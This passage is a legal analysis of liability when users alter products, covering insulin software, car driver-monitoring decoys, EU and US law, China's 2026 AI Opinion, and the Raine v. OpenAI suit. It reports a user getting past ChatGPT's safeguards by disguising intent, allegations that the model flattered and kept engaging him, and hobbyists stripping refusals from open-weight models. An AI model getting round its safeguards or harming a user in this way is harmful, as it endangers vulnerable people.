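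A publisher of insulin software still has responsibilities that a solitary user doesn't. Arneson objects to absolute rules against paternalism partly because people differ widely, through no fault of their own, in their ability to choose well. Someone who builds a system for herself can judge her own ability, but a publisher has to expect every kind of user, including parents acting for children. *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains that the community publishes its code for everyone but leaves each user to build a system and run it at their own risk. Having to build the system deters some people who wouldn't take the trouble to learn, but it selects for patience and technical skill rather than good judgement about insulin. If a publisher makes installation much easier, cautious default limits and prompt warnings about faults become more important.

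### A conclusion about particular uses

When all four premises are true, the argument creates a strong presumption in the user's favour, though perhaps not an absolute right. Arneson argues that interference can be justified if it barely restricts a person's freedom and prevents an enormous harm. For example, a pump might block any single dose ten times larger than its wearer has ever needed. The wearer loses practically nothing, and the cap could save her life if she mistypes a number. A manufacturer could reasonably keep that cap even if she objected. A fixed glucose target that she has to live with every night restricts her much more, so it needs a much better justification.

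The presumption applies to a particular use by a particular person, so defending a modification's most sympathetic user doesn't show that the modification is acceptable in general. The woman on the track has a good case only until she reaches the public road, the surveyor only until ten o'clock, and the researcher only until she uploads the model.

One legitimate use of a product doesn't rule out a general ban on it. Very few buyers of steering wheel weights have a private track, and police can't check where each buyer uses one. Banning the sale takes a little amusement from the few track drivers and protects many other people. By contrast, a ban on open-source insulin software would take a treatment away from thousands of adults to protect mostly those same adults from a risk that many of them understand.

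## Who answers for harm after a user has changed the product

A cyclist hit by an altered car needs someone to pay for her treatment, whether or not the owner had a good reason for altering the car. The owner may have little money or insurance, the seller of the device used to alter the car may have disappeared, and the carmaker will argue that it didn't build the car in that condition.

### When an alteration frees the manufacturer

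In most US states, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law, which many states followed, limited this strict liability to products that reach the user without substantial change.

New York applies that limit firmly. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. The state's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that manufacturers aren't responsible for an alteration that destroys a key safety feature, even a foreseeable one, because they can't be expected to design safeguards that customers can't get round.

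The same court softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery worker, lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone at the shop had removed its guard. Hobart had built the grinder in 1961 without a warning. It knew that many customers took the guards off, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about using a machine without its guard, even if it isn't liable for the design. A warning costs far less than a redesign, and a manufacturer can learn after the sale what customers do with its products. A jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the shop, and a later jury found Liriano one third responsible.

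A duty to warn does little for people who already know the danger, such as those who buy doll heads to fool a car's driver-monitoring system. A friend who borrows the car without knowing about the decoy has a better claim.

Other states give more weight to what the manufacturer could foresee. Under California's standard jury instructions, alteration or misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

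New York's rule is easier to apply, but it gives a company little reason to fix a safeguard that customers routinely defeat. California's rule gives the company that reason, but it may make a careful company liable for what a determined customer does. Under either rule, a court could usefully consider a question from the German factory survey, which was whether the job could be done safely with the machine's guard in place.

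### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. A change is substantial if product safety rules class it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, the change has to meet two conditions:

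- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Changes made through software count in the same way as physical ones, as DataGuidance explains.

The rule on modifiers applies only to commercial activity, because the directive defines both supplying a product and putting it into service as commercial acts. A company that alters cars and sells them becomes their manufacturer, but an owner who alters her own car and drives it to work does not. She remains liable under ordinary national law if she carelessly hurts someone.

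Under the condition about foresight, the better known a modification is, the harder it is to call substantial, because the manufacturer's risk assessment is more likely to have covered it. Responsibility then tends to stay with the manufacturer, which at least had the chance to address the problem.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect lies in software it still controls, including through the ability to send updates, or in the absence of an update needed for safety. Tesla regularly changes its cars remotely, which Hobart could not do with a grinder it had sold decades earlier. If a carmaker learned that its camera accepted plastic heads as drivers but didn't fix it, an injured person could argue that the missing update was the defect.

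The directive also treats an injured user differently from an injured bystander. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the award or refuse it. No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so Tesla's warning that owners would be "100% liable" while using an unlocking device could not defeat a pedestrian's claim under these rules.

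Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. The exemption protects the volunteers behind open-source insulin programs, but not a company that sells a pump containing such a program. It may also protect a hobbyist who removes an AI model's refusals and posts the result for free. Even without the exemption, the hobbyist would not be supplying the model commercially. Removing refusals also takes far less compute than the AI Act's threshold for people who modify models, so neither law is likely to apply to the hobbyist.

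### Whom the prohibitions bind

Compensation comes after an injury. Lawmakers can also ban the alteration itself, but they have to decide whether the ban applies to everyone or only to businesses.

The US vehicle safety statute bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling any device installed in a car to meet a federal safety standard. Congress added this rule in October 1974, in the same act that ended the seat belt interlock requirement. The rule does not cover owners, so federal law leaves them free to disconnect safety equipment in their own cars. State law may still forbid it, and a driver who stops watching the road can be charged with reckless driving.

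Another gap in the rule is that it protects only equipment that a federal standard requires. US standards have not required cars with Level 2 driver assistance to monitor the driver, so a garage that disconnected the driver-monitoring camera might not break the rule either. NHTSA relied on its separate power over accessories for its 2018 order against the seller of a steering wheel weight.

The Clean Air Act is much broader. It forbids "any person", including the owner, to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat those controls. Before adjustment for inflation, the civil penalty is up to $2,500 for an individual and $25,000 for a manufacturer or dealer.

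An American who removes the soot filter from his pickup breaks federal law, but hanging a weight on his steering wheel doesn't violate the vehicle safety statute. Risk to other people can't explain the difference, since both acts endanger strangers and the weight could kill someone immediately.

Many vehicle owners remove emission controls even though the law prohibits it. In 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade. Checking private vehicles one at a time is slow, so the agency has concentrated on businesses that sell or install the parts used to defeat the controls.

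In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system, which monitors the emission controls. Civil cases remain possible. The tampering ban carries only civil penalties, and prosecutors had brought criminal charges under a separate provision on monitoring devices. The EPA's 2026 guidance on farm machinery covers temporary overrides for repair and does not legalise permanent removal.

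South Korea's ban on unauthorised software changes applies to owners, so police could refer 80 of them to prosecutors. China may adopt a similar rule. Its *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, according to an unofficial translation, would bar organisations and individuals from changing a motor vehicle's registered safety parameters without authorisation. It would also require makers of electric bicycles to take effective measures against tampering. That combination makes sense for e-bikes, because making the speed cap harder to lift at the factory costs far less than having police test bicycles in traffic.

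### What the copyright exemptions allow

An American owner who changes a machine's software can violate copyright law even if no safety rule forbids the change. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the software in a car or a pump. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, most recently in October 2024.

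The copyright exemption for vehicles covers diagnosis, repair and "lawful modification". Someone who breaks a lock to disable emission controls violates the Clean Air Act, so they probably lose the exemption as well. The exemption also leaves out programs accessed through a separate subscription, so it may not help someone who unlocks a driving feature that the carmaker rents out by the month. The Librarian of Congress first granted the exemption in 2015, but it took effect a year later, which gave the transport and environmental agencies time to prepare.

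The exemption for medical devices covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair, but does not mention modification. A separate exemption lets patients, or people acting for them, access the data from their own devices. That would help someone whose glucose sensor encrypts its readings, but it doesn't clearly cover breaking a lock so that a new controller can command a pump.

Both exemptions cover the person who breaks the lock, but not anyone who sells or distributes tools for doing it. This is a problem for a community in which a few programmers write the software that everyone else installs. The problem mostly doesn't arise with open-weight models, because the developer publishes the weights without a lock.

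A copyright exemption removes one legal objection to an alteration but doesn't establish that the alteration is safe. The agencies responsible for roads, aviation and medical devices handle safety and any other remaining objections. This division is sensible because copyright officials have no way to test a brake controller. It fails only where people assume that another agency has a rule and none does, as with driver monitoring in the United States.

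### China's September 2026 Opinion

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its first set of judicial rules for disputes involving AI. Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) reports that courts are to impose criminal liability on someone who switches on driver assistance, uses a privately installed accessory to evade its monitoring and causes a road accident, if the conduct amounts to a crime.

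That last condition matters because the Opinion does not create a new offence. China's existing crime of causing a traffic accident generally requires a death, a serious injury or heavy property damage. A sober driver who fools the monitor and causes only a minor collision could therefore avoid prosecution, unlike the drunk driver in guiding case 271.

The civil rules are less favourable to carmakers than the criminal rule might suggest. When a vehicle defect and the driver's fault both contribute to the same harm, the victim may claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller together. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (2026) concludes that a carmaker can't escape product liability just because the driver was using the assistance system.

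Each party pays in proportion to its responsibility, or an equal share if the court can't work out the proportions. According to Yicai, the court's official commentary argues that being able to sue the manufacturer matters greatly when the driver has no money and the insurance falls short. But if a court finds the driver 80% responsible and the driver can't pay, the manufacturer still owes only its 20%.

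The Opinion also addresses proof. Courts may order carmakers and other holders of vehicle data to provide true and complete records of what the system did. Without those records, a victim could rarely show that the car had a defect.

### Bypassed safeguards as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Chatbot makers have begun to argue that a user who got past a safeguard is responsible for what followed. The leading case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2025).

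In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, so far as anything had caused it, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Futurism reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get round its warnings. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, under which users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

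The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act. Storyboard18 cites TechCrunch for the exchange. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. The chat logs OpenAI filed are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account of the conversations.

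Raine did not alter the product. If OpenAI's account is right, he got past a safeguard through the wording of his messages, which is closer to misuse than to removing a limit. OpenAI also had far more control than a company has over a product in a customer's possession, because every message passed through OpenAI's computers.

Two of OpenAI's own points weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable. A company that writes a clause against bypassing its safeguards has considered that people might do so. And if the system recognised danger more than 100 times, a jury may ask why it continued the conversation. OpenAI's best reply is that cutting off a distressed person can also do harm, and that no filter can detect every disguised request. This is a serious argument about design that doesn't depend on blaming the user.

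The whole dispute may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that a chatbot classed as a product falls under a well-developed and, in some people's view, punitive body of law. OpenAI says it provides a service. If it wins that point, the family would mainly have to prove negligence, and foreseeable misuse would again be an issue.

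On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint handling. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move, Raine's father opposed it, and the order paused every case until a trial judge took over. Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), after a July hearing, that the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and the court had still not resolved whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over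 Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Blaming the user works less well when someone else is hurt, because the victim never accepted the terms of use. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues instead that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

If someone had removed the refusals from an open-weight model, its developer would have a stronger version of the Raine defence, because the model itself would have changed and the developer could neither see nor stop its use. But the developer could not easily call the change unforeseeable, because thousands of uncensored models are already public.

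### One crash and four defendants

Suppose a driver in an EU country owns a car that went on sale in 2027. She buys a device that makes the car's attention monitor report that she is watching the road. The seller built the device around a program that a volunteer wrote and published for free. While she reads her messages, the driver assistance fails to recognise a cyclist and the car hits him. His lifelong care will cost €3 million.

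His claim against the driver is the simplest. She is liable under ordinary national law because she failed in her duty to watch the road. Her compulsory insurance would normally pay first, but suppose it stops at €1.3 million, the EU's minimum cover for one injured person, and she has no other money.

The device seller's defence, that the device did exactly what the advertisement promised, will be weak because under the directive a product must provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and a device whose only function is to disable a safeguard can hardly do that. Collecting the money is harder. If the seller is outside the EU, the cyclist can claim against the importer or, failing that, sometimes against the company that stored and shipped the device. If the driver ordered it directly from abroad, the cyclist may have nobody to claim against.

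The volunteer who wrote the program is probably not liable under the directive, because the program was free and non-commercial. The seller put it into a commercial product and is liable for the whole device. The cyclist could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, but would have to show that publishing the code breached a duty to him. The cyclist's case would be stronger if the volunteer had written the program specifically to fool attention monitors than if the seller had adapted a program meant for research.

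That leaves the carmaker, the only defendant certain to have enough money. The cyclist's stronger argument is that the monitor was defective because it accepted a crude false signal that the company knew about and could have blocked with an update. That argument probably fails if the device sending the signal was new and sophisticated, but it might succeed if the device had been on sale for two years. The cyclist could also argue that the driving software was defective because it missed him, but the carmaker would answer that a Level 2 system is expected to miss things, which is why the driver has to watch. A court can order the carmaker to disclose its records. If the carmaker refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the carmaker proves otherwise.

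Now suppose the court finds the car defective and considers the driver 60% responsible, the seller 25% and the carmaker 15%. The seller has vanished. The table shows what the cyclist would receive under the directive and under a rule of separate shares like the one in the Chinese Opinion.

| Source of payment | EU directive | Separate shares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's insurance | €1.3 million | €1.3 million |
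| Device seller | Nothing | Nothing |
| Carmaker | €1.7 million | €0.45 million |
| Total received | €3 million | €1.75 million |

The European result is hard on a carmaker that bears only 15% of the responsibility, although the carmaker may try to recover money from the seller if the seller can be found. The alternative rule leaves an innocent man €1.25 million short. If the court finds no defect in the car, he receives only the insurance money under either rule.

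If the driver was also hurt, she could bring her own claim against the carmaker for the same defect. But the court could reduce her compensation, possibly to nothing, because she had deliberately fooled the monitor.
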